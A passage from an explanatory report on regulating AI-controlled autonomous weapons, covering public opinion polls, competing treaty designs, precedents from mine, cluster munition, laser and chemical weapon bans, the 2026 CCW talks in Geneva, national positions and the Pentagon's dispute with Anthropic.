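| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62%, of whom 49 points would allow research | Morning Consult, 2026 |
| Research and develop them for understanding and defence, even without deploying them | 71% | Not given | Morning Consult, 2026 |
| Ever let AI weapons decide to take a life | 29% | 57% | Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026 |

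People who took the March poll also gave different answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing. Almost three-quarters supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, but only 57% rejected weapons that decide by themselves. Gallup found that opinions changed when people believed another country was developing the weapons.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 Americans, who saw arguments for and against a treaty before giving their decision. Between 60 and 64% found the arguments against convincing, and 74 to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, so at least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing. 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty that bans the development of lethal autonomous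 weapons and sets up an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. This is the best American evidence on a ban itself, because people had seen the objections first.

#### Conscience or results

Researchers disagree about whether polls like these measure conscience. Horowitz found in an experiment that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that he had led people to think only about usefulness, and so had measured when they will set their moral concerns aside rather than what those concerns are. Horowitz defended the experiment in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

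Later experiments suggest that many people care about results. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than systems that people operate. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

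But Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in *Morally opposed?* that strong moral conviction is also common, and that only some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. If armies proved that their drones made fewer mistakes than pilots, opposition would probably fall but not disappear.

### Four designs applied to one drone

Governments and campaigners have proposed several kinds of restriction, which can be compared using the example of a hypothetical small winged drone that can search 20 square kilometres for two hours. In one setting it attacks anything it recognises as a military vehicle, and in another it attacks people on foot. It attacks without human approval in both settings.

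| Design | Hunting vehicles | Hunting people | What an investigator must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Illegal | Illegal | Whether a person approved the attack |
| Ban on targeting people, rules for the rest | Legal if the army follows the rules | Illegal | What the software was looking for |
| Limits on time, area and target type | Legal for a short search of a small area | Legal only if people are a permitted target type | The settings at launch |
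| Non-binding code | Left to existing law and the army's promises | Left to existing law and the army's promises | Whether the attack broke existing law |

A full ban is the simplest rule to state, but an army could comply by adding an "approve" button that operators press by reflex. That would move deaths from the strict count to the broad count without preventing any. A ban would therefore have to define how much the operator must see and understand, which is what diplomats mean by meaningful human control. It would also need an exception for ship defence guns. Aguirre knows of nobody who wants to prohibit them.

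#### A ban on targeting people

The Red Cross and Aguirre's Future of Life Institute both favour some version of the second design. It prohibits the setting to which the moral argument applies most clearly, and lets armies keep the weapons they value most against tanks and missiles. But a drone that destroys a truck also kills the driver, and an army truck can look much like a farmer's. Even if states allowed only targets such as tanks, as the Red Cross wants, the strict count would still include every soldier killed inside them.

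The Red Cross also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. They adapt a method from climate research that divides risk into four parts. For the imaginary drone, the *hazard* includes its warhead and error rate, and the *exposure* is the number of civilians on the roads below. The *vulnerability* is higher if those civilians have had no warning or cannot leave. The *response* covers safeguards, such as a boundary the drone cannot cross or a way to switch it off remotely.

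States would then compare the total risk with the amount a community is willing to accept. Blanchard and colleagues admit that this community is hard to define when the rules are international. This is a serious problem, because the army that launches the drone gets the benefit while the people under it bear most of the risk.

#### Limits on time, area and target

Limiting the area and duration of a drone's search reduces the risk of false alarms even if the software stays the same. Suppose 100 different civilian vehicles pass through the drone's 20 square kilometres each hour, and the software mistakes 1% of them for military ones. In two hours the drone would scan 200 civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. If a treaty limited the search to two square kilometres and 20 minutes, the drone would scan only three or four, assuming traffic falls in proportion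 to the area. The chance of a false alarm would be about 3%.

The drone would also find far fewer real targets. Someone would have to look at the area first, because the commander would need to know roughly where the enemy vehicles were before launching it. Campaigners would regard that requirement as the purpose of the rule, but an army that has lost its reconnaissance drones to jamming would see it as the main drawback.

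#### Codes and confidence-building measures

Non-binding codes are the easiest for governments to accept. They include a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a Paris declaration on human control of weapons that use AI, and the documents from the REAIM summits. Human Rights Watch credits them with raising awareness but says their abstract language about "responsibility" could obscure duties that states already have. An army could launch the imaginary drone in either setting and still call its use responsible.

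Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises donors not to concentrate on a binding ban, which it calls "not the most tractable solution". It recommends confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, and research on the danger of war between major powers. It suggests starting with the states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps in talks between two governments, rather than trying to include every state. Human Rights Watch and its partners disagree and call treaty negotiations with a deadline "the only credible way" to respond.

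They disagree partly because they worry about different kinds of deaths. Two nuclear powers could agree to keep the imaginary drone away from a disputed border, or to warn each other before they fly it there. That might prevent an accidental escalation that could kill millions, and neither government would have to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. But the agreement would not protect a truck driver in a civil war whose vehicle matches the drone's stored profile.

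## What earlier weapons treaties achieved

States have restricted anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and chemical weapons by treaty. Members have mostly complied and have destroyed tens of millions of weapons. The number of lives this saved is harder to estimate, because the countries at war are often those that never joined.

### Anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in December 1997, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Mines that only a vehicle sets off remain legal. The treaty has 162 members, but the 35 states outside it include the United States, Russia, China and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

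The treaty has no standing team of inspectors. Members report on their own stocks, and campaigners check these reports against public information in a yearly survey, the Landmine Monitor. The first edition, which Human Rights Watch published, reported that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had apparently used mines in 1998, after signing the treaty. Campaigners can expose a breach but cannot make a government correct it. Greece should have destroyed its stocks by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still had mines in 2025.

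Even so, most members complied. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counts 94 states that have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. It lists only 12 countries outside the treaty as producers, and four of those appear to be actively making or developing mines. Armies also seem to lay far fewer mines than in the mid-1990s, when the United Nations and the US government estimated that armies and rebels laid 2.5 million a year while clearance teams removed 80,000. No comparable estimate exists for today, but the 2026 survey names only five governments that recently used anti-personnel mines, with the United States as a possible sixth.

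#### Casualties since the treaty

The table shows how many people the Landmine Monitor recorded as killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in selected years, using revised totals where they exist. In 2025, 1,955 of the 6,929 casualties died.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,000 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2014 | 3,695 |
| 2015 | 6,967 |
| 2016 | 9,437 |
| 2017 | 7,239 |
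| 2018 | About 7,000 |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,709 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Only estimates exist for the years before the treaty. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Land-mine casualties show signs of global decline* that 26,000 casualties a year were common in the mid-1990s. The fall from that level to 2013 would be 87%, but this compares an estimate of all casualties with a count of recorded ones. Recorded casualties fell by 63% from 1999 to 2013, and in 2025 they were 23% below the 1999 level. The true fall was probably larger, because researchers now find more of the victims. Landmine Monitor (2019) notes that the 1999 count probably missed another 7,000 to 13,000 people.

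The yearly changes are also uncertain. Landmine Monitor (2018) raised the total for 2016 from 8,605 to 9,437, an increase of 10%, as large as the reported rise from 2024 to 2025.

The totals also include devices that the treaty does not ban, such as unexploded shells. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, up from 439 in 2020. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make themselves, caused another 2,077. The treaty bans most of these too, but armed groups can't join it. Swissinfo's *Recent rise in landmine casualty rates is a ‘disturbing trend’* reports that in 2019 the campaign's director, Hector Guerra, credited the treaty with stigmatising mines among states and linked the rise in casualties to improvised mines.

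#### Other reasons for the fall

Casualties might have fallen even without a treaty, because several wars ended and teams cleared much of the mined land. In Cambodia, casualties fell from more than 1,200 a year in the late 1990s to 211 in 2011, according to Article 36's *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves*. Cambodia joined the treaty, but its long civil war also ended in the late 1990s, and the charity MAG had been clearing mines there since 1992. The treaty probably still helped, since it set deadlines for clearing mines and gave donors a reason to fund the work.

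Clearance alone could not have kept up with the mine-laying of the 1990s. Teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that pace, removing the mines laid in one year of the mid-1990s would take more than 20 years. The drop in mine-laying must therefore have mattered a great deal, but it is unclear how much of the drop resulted from the treaty and how much from wars ending.

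The later rises in casualties also followed wars. Landmine Monitor (2016) attributes the jump in 2015 to fighting in Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and partly to new surveys of injured people in Libya and Syria. Casualties can also rise when peace returns. In Syria, they rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria and Myanmar, which had 1,891 casualties, together accounted for just over half of the world's recorded total that year. Neither country belongs to the treaty.

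That is weak evidence that membership protects people, because governments that expect to need mines are also the least likely to join. A fairer comparison would need two similar countries in similar wars, only one of which had joined. The best evidence that the treaty saved lives is that an army can't lay a mine it has destroyed. The treaty probably prevented many casualties, but nobody can say how many, because armies would never have laid all 55 million of the mines they destroyed.

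#### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They were the first members to leave, and cited the threat from Russia. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these would equal nearly 30% of all the mines that members have destroyed.

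Some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Latvia's military advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and its commander said that more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. In March 2025, both countries' defence ministers recommended withdrawal.

Ukraine is still a member, but in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ends. The treaty does not allow this. The National reports that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, 3D-printing some and dropping some from drones.

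Experts disagree about how useful the mines are. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who thought the mines could help slow Russian advances. The ICRC points out that in 2003 coalition forces got through extensive minefields around Baghdad within hours. Both can be right, because a minefield delays an attacker much longer if the defender has drones or artillery to fire on anyone clearing it.

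### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to go off and later kill civilians as mines do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. It has more than 110 members, but the United States, Russia, Ukraine, China and Israel have not joined. As with the mine treaty, members report on their own compliance and campaigners check the reports.

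By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, and no member is known to have used the weapons since joining. Casualties have depended mainly on what non-members do. The Christian Science Monitor reports that casualties doubled to 971 in 2016, when Syria was at war. They reached nearly 1,200 in 2022, mostly in Ukraine, where both armies have used cluster munitions. The United States began sending the weapons to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

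The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition containing fewer than ten smaller explosives if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy or disable itself if it misses. Its drafters treated a sensor that picks out a tank as a way to protect civilians, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might have to restrict the same feature.

### Blinding lasers

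In 1995 members of the CCW banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. About 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted the ban, which involves no inspections. Iran and North Korea have not accepted it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons like the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because governments acted before armies had used the weapons widely. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the United States cancelled a similar project. No army is known to have blinded soldiers with such lasers on any scale since. However, there were almost no casualties before the ban, so comparing casualties before and after cannot show whether it worked.

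Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. They could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people, and they already had many other ways to disable a soldier. It is too late to ban autonomous drones before anyone uses them, since Russia has probably fielded some already.

### Chemical weapons

States have banned chemical weapons twice. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but let states keep making them, and it had no inspectors. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans production and possession. It has 193 members, but Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

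The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest checks of the four treaties. A permanent organisation in The Hague inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants. It has confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023. But inspectors can only confirm the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but international investigators later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. They also found that Syrian forces had attacked towns from the air with chlorine, which any country may keep because waterworks need it.

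Chemical weapons killed perhaps 2,000 people in Syria's war, compared with Kallenborn's figure of about 90,000 for the First World War. The ban accounts for some of the difference, but armies also had other reasons to avoid gas. Masks protect trained soldiers, wind can blow the gas back, and an enemy can retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation probably did as much as the Geneva Protocol to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War.

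### How autonomous drones compare

A ban is easier to keep if armies don't value the weapon much and outsiders can detect cheating, and harder if the weapon is cheap and most of its parts are sold in ordinary shops.

| Weapon | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach | Cost | Civilian use of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate and disputed | Fairly high, because mines stay in the ground | A few dollars each | Low for factory-made mines, higher for improvised ones |
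| Cluster munitions | High against spread-out troops | High, because unexploded pieces remain | Moderate, but they need artillery, rockets or aircraft | Very low |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Moderate, because other lasers can also injure eyes | Moderate | High for lasers in general |
| Chemical weapons | Low against soldiers with masks, high against civilians | High for large stocks, lower for chlorine | Low for chlorine, higher for nerve agents | High |
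| Autonomous drones | High and rising | Low, because the difference is mostly in the software | Hundreds of dollars for simple ones | Very high for cameras, chips and software |

Of the weapons covered by earlier treaties, anti-personnel mines are the most similar to autonomous drones. Both are cheap enough to use in huge numbers, attack without anyone approving each strike, and can be built by armed groups. But drones are more useful to armies than mines are, and breaches of a drone treaty would be harder to prove, because wreckage seldom shows who or what chose the target.

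On the optimistic reading, the mine treaty shows that a ban can work without the great powers or inspectors. Countries had failed to agree on a ban under the CCW, which requires consensus, so in October 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 countries signed the treaty 14 months later. Most armies then gave up a weapon they had used for decades, and few countries still make it. A drone treaty could similarly shrink the market for weapons that hunt people and keep them from governments and armed groups that can't build their own. If it reduced the 840,000 deaths in the middle projection by 63%, as much as recorded mine casualties had fallen by 2013, autonomous drones would kill about 530,000 fewer people. If it reduced them by 23%, as much as mine casualties had fallen by 2025, drones would kill about 190,000 fewer. Neither figure is an estimate of lives saved,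 because the treaty did not cause all of the fall in mine casualties and other weapons would kill some of the same people.

On the pessimistic reading, most members gave up mines when they didn't expect to fight a land war, and five of them left once they feared one. Autonomous drones are emerging during such a war. The mine treaty could also save lives long after the fighting stopped, because it required members to clear their land. Drones leave much less behind, so a drone treaty would have to save lives mainly by changing how armies fight, which the mine treaty has been weakest at doing. About 96% of the people killed by drones of all kinds in 2025 were soldiers in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Even a ban on every armed drone would not have prevented those deaths if Russia and Ukraine alone had disobeyed it.

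## The treaty negotiations and national policies

The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia or Ukraine, can block a rule on autonomous weapons. The need for consensus led to a compromise in November 2026, when the members agreed to spend two more years writing an international instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

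### From 2014 to 2025

The convention's members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Many governments hoped for binding limits at the December 2021 review conference, but *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reported that it ended without any.

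In 2023 the members gave the group a more specific task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes their instruction to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They added that this should not prejudge the instrument's nature, so the group could draft the parts of a treaty without agreeing that the result would be one. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, noted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that no earlier mandate had lasted three years. The members also asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could, but it needed until September 2026.

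In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the chair's working draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a group that monitors disarmament meetings, called the statement a highlight of a week that delegates had spent mostly on technical wording. They had argued, for example, about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred term, "judgment", with the one campaigners prefer, "control".

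At their annual meeting that November, the members did not take up Brazil's offer. According to Reaching Critical Will, the meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its central paragraph describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari analyses this paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026).

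The corresponding sentence of the December 2025 draft did not mention loss of life. The addition could exclude from the definition a weapon that only destroys other machines, such as a drone that rams other drones. But the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and a warhead that can sink an uncrewed boat can usually sink a crewed one, so the addition may exclude very little.

The definition is based on what a weapon can do, so it also classifies weapons rather than individual attacks. If a loitering munition has one mode that requires an operator's approval and another that doesn't, it would be an autonomous weapon under the text even when the operator approves every strike. The strict count would exclude deaths from those strikes.

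Sari is more concerned about the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which he takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one drone's camera may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it and a second drone may attack it. The next attack may use a different combination. Under the new wording, each component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack. The chair said the change did not alter the meaning, but Sari doubts this. If he is right, states may have to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

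The ICRC, writing before the last week of bargaining, praised the draft of August 2026 for capturing much of what the group had discussed and showing where governments had moved closer together. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, had warned earlier in the year that states might spend that last session deleting paragraphs. Human Rights Watch (2026) later called the final report "significantly watered down".

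### How many states want a treaty

Governments and campaigners have published very different numbers of supporters, mainly because they counted support for different things.

| What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Negotiations based on the chair's draft, September 2025 | 42 |
| Negotiations based on the chair's draft, August 2026 | More than 70 |
| A strict mandate to negotiate during 2027, October 2026 | 50 |
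| A UN resolution calling for negotiations, October 2026 | 163 |
| A treaty, in statements at the November 2026 conference | More than 95 |

The second figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 300 organisations, which notes that 66 of those states belonged to the convention. That is just over half of the 128 members, enough to win a majority vote but not enough when a single objection can block a decision. The last figure also comes from the coalition.

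The 163 votes came in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five states that voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

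Support in the committee has hardly grown since 2023, when 164 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. That resolution asked for much less, so getting about the same support for a call to negotiate is some progress. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Before the conference, treaty supporters had proposed an Irish-led plan for three negotiating sessions in 2027. The sessions would have lasted 25 days in total and produced a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also called for a one-year mandate.

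The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled within hours. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so the members could not adopt an agenda. According to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026), Russia accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

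The members then talked informally behind closed doors for much of the week. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On Friday night the delegates had to move from the main hall to a smaller room upstairs so that technicians could prepare the hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. They reached agreement shortly before five on Saturday morning, 21 November.

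Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the procedural dispute had also kept the convention's members from reviewing how well they were carrying out its existing rules, at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

### What the new mandate requires

Under the agreed text, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. The instrument will cover how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, how states should implement that law, and other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

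Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so "elaborate" was chosen as a compromise, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. "Negotiate" usually implies a treaty, while "elaborate" can also apply to a code of conduct. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may keep but should regulate.

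The table compares the result with the group's previous mandate and with proposals that failed.

| Mandate | Task | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | Three years | Left open |
| Irish-led proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding |
| American proposal | Negotiate | Five years | Not reported |
| Draft from the last night | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law | Not reported | Binding, as a protocol |
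| Adopted in November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Two years | Left open until a recommendation in 2028 |

By the end, the supporters were asking for little. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes the draft in the fourth row, which AFP saw. The draft, which failed, would have turned existing law into a protocol, with room for new rules only "where appropriate".

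The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because the group must now write the instrument itself rather than list its possible parts. The main weakness is that the 2028 recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a binding protocol the same way as in 2026.

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews reported her saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to begin negotiating binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments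 of putting the problem off for another two years.

A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect almost three years after adoption, and the one on unexploded munitions, the convention's most recent, took effect after three years. If members adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and accepted it at the same pace, it would take effect in late 2031.

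In the middle projection above, autonomous drones kill about 3,000 people from 2027 to 2031, less than 0.5% of the total for the century. If they caused a quarter of all drone deaths from the start, they would kill about 57,000 people in those years. On the slower path, how armies use the delay matters more than the deaths during it. By 2031 armies may have bought weapons, trained crews and written plans that depend on autonomy, so they would have much more to give up under a treaty.

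### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Press reports describe Russia as obstructing the conference but differ on how far other countries shared its aims. A diplomat told AFP anonymously that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others stood behind Russia. The Associated Press reported that activists blamed both Russia and the United States, though it described that week's obstruction as largely Russian.

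Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had not acted in good faith, while American delegates had sought a statement that everyone could accept. It also reports that the United States hesitated to commit to a binding protocol. Before the conference, the Guardian had named Israel among the countries opposed to a timetable for binding rules.

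Most likely, Russia blocked the talks while the United States and Israel wanted a weak result and seldom had to fight for it. Because decisions required consensus, one country's open objection was enough to block a text, and others who disliked it could stay silent. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have accepted the last draft if Russia had, although the American proposal for five years of negotiations suggests that it objected more to finishing soon than to negotiating. Most of the bargaining took place in private, so there may never be an official record of who rejected which words.

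### Where other governments stand

**China** has kept what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". It abstained in October, but in November the Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Chinese diplomats have supported prohibitions since 2018, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. The features they listed that year included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could teach itself new behaviour. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China. China also risked little by being open to a protocol in November, since Russia was certain to object.

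**Ukraine** is in the same group of states, according to LB.ua, which is also repeating the Guardian's reporting. Ukraine's former defence minister has said its forces are testing weapons that select their own targets, so its support for a protocol probably depends on what the protocol would prohibit and whether it would also bind Russia.

**India** voted against the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023 and has argued that a binding instrument would be premature. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals and wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

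**Israel** has voted against the last two resolutions and prefers to rely on existing law. It makes the Harpy, one of the few weapons on sale that clearly fit every definition of autonomy discussed earlier.

European governments are harder to classify. France, Germany and Italy were among the 50 states that called for a strict mandate in October, but Antena 3's summary lists France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law, along with Britain, Turkey, Japan and South Korea. France was trying to build support for an instrument that combined binding rules with voluntary measures, so a reporter could count it as a supporter or an opponent of a binding law. Britain did not join the October call and has long argued that existing law is enough.

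Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for immediate negotiations. None of them is a leading developer of military drones, so their own restraint would save few lives directly.

### American policy

The United States argues that each state should control autonomous weapons itself, in line with humanitarian law. Its main written rule is still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2023, which requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and for some weapons and missions the appropriate level may be only the decision to launch.

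The administration's priorities have shifted towards speed. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that President Donald Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy. It also describes a January 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with a plan to adopt military AI faster. The Pentagon has since formed a working group on autonomous weapons, and in April 2026 the press reported on a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is unclear from the name whether people or machines will choose the command's targets, because armed forces also call drones autonomous when they only navigate by themselves.

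American officials have not rejected human control in principle. At the Geneva conference, the US delegation said that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had discussed the need for it that week.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest argument over American policy in 2026 was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to write contracts that allow any lawful use of the AI the Pentagon buys. Anthropic, which already had a contract, insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

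Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that current frontier models are not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he did not oppose the weapons on principle and said they might prove critical for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy.

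The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

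OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The published terms bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen this limit by rewriting its policy, which it can do without asking OpenAI.

The dispute concerned the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Judging by the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia, a drone that finds and attacks vehicles can run on a small image-recognition program and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. An AI company's refusal could therefore slow the automation of planning and command, where large models are most useful, but would probably prevent few of the deaths in the strict count.

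### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules could negotiate among themselves without waiting for Russia, as they did over anti-personnel mines, or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by vote. Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum before the Geneva meeting. After the meeting, the ICRC urged governments to "find a way to deliver" what 163 states had called for. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, notes that regional meetings from Latin America to Africa have also called for regulation.

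The UN General Assembly has moved weapons treaties forward without consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three. Four years later, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference convened by the Assembly, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between these two cases. Dozens of countries might join, but Russia, Israel and the United States would almost certainly stay out. As with the mine treaty, the effect on deaths would depend on where wars take place. The treaty would be most likely to protect people in civil wars where both the government and the countries supplying weapons had joined.

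Supporters also have to decide when to leave the current talks. If they start separate talks in 2027, Russia and the United States can say the majority abandoned a process it had just agreed to. If they wait for the recommendation in 2028 and one government blocks it, they will have lost two years but find it easier to persuade cautious states such as France and Germany to negotiate elsewhere.
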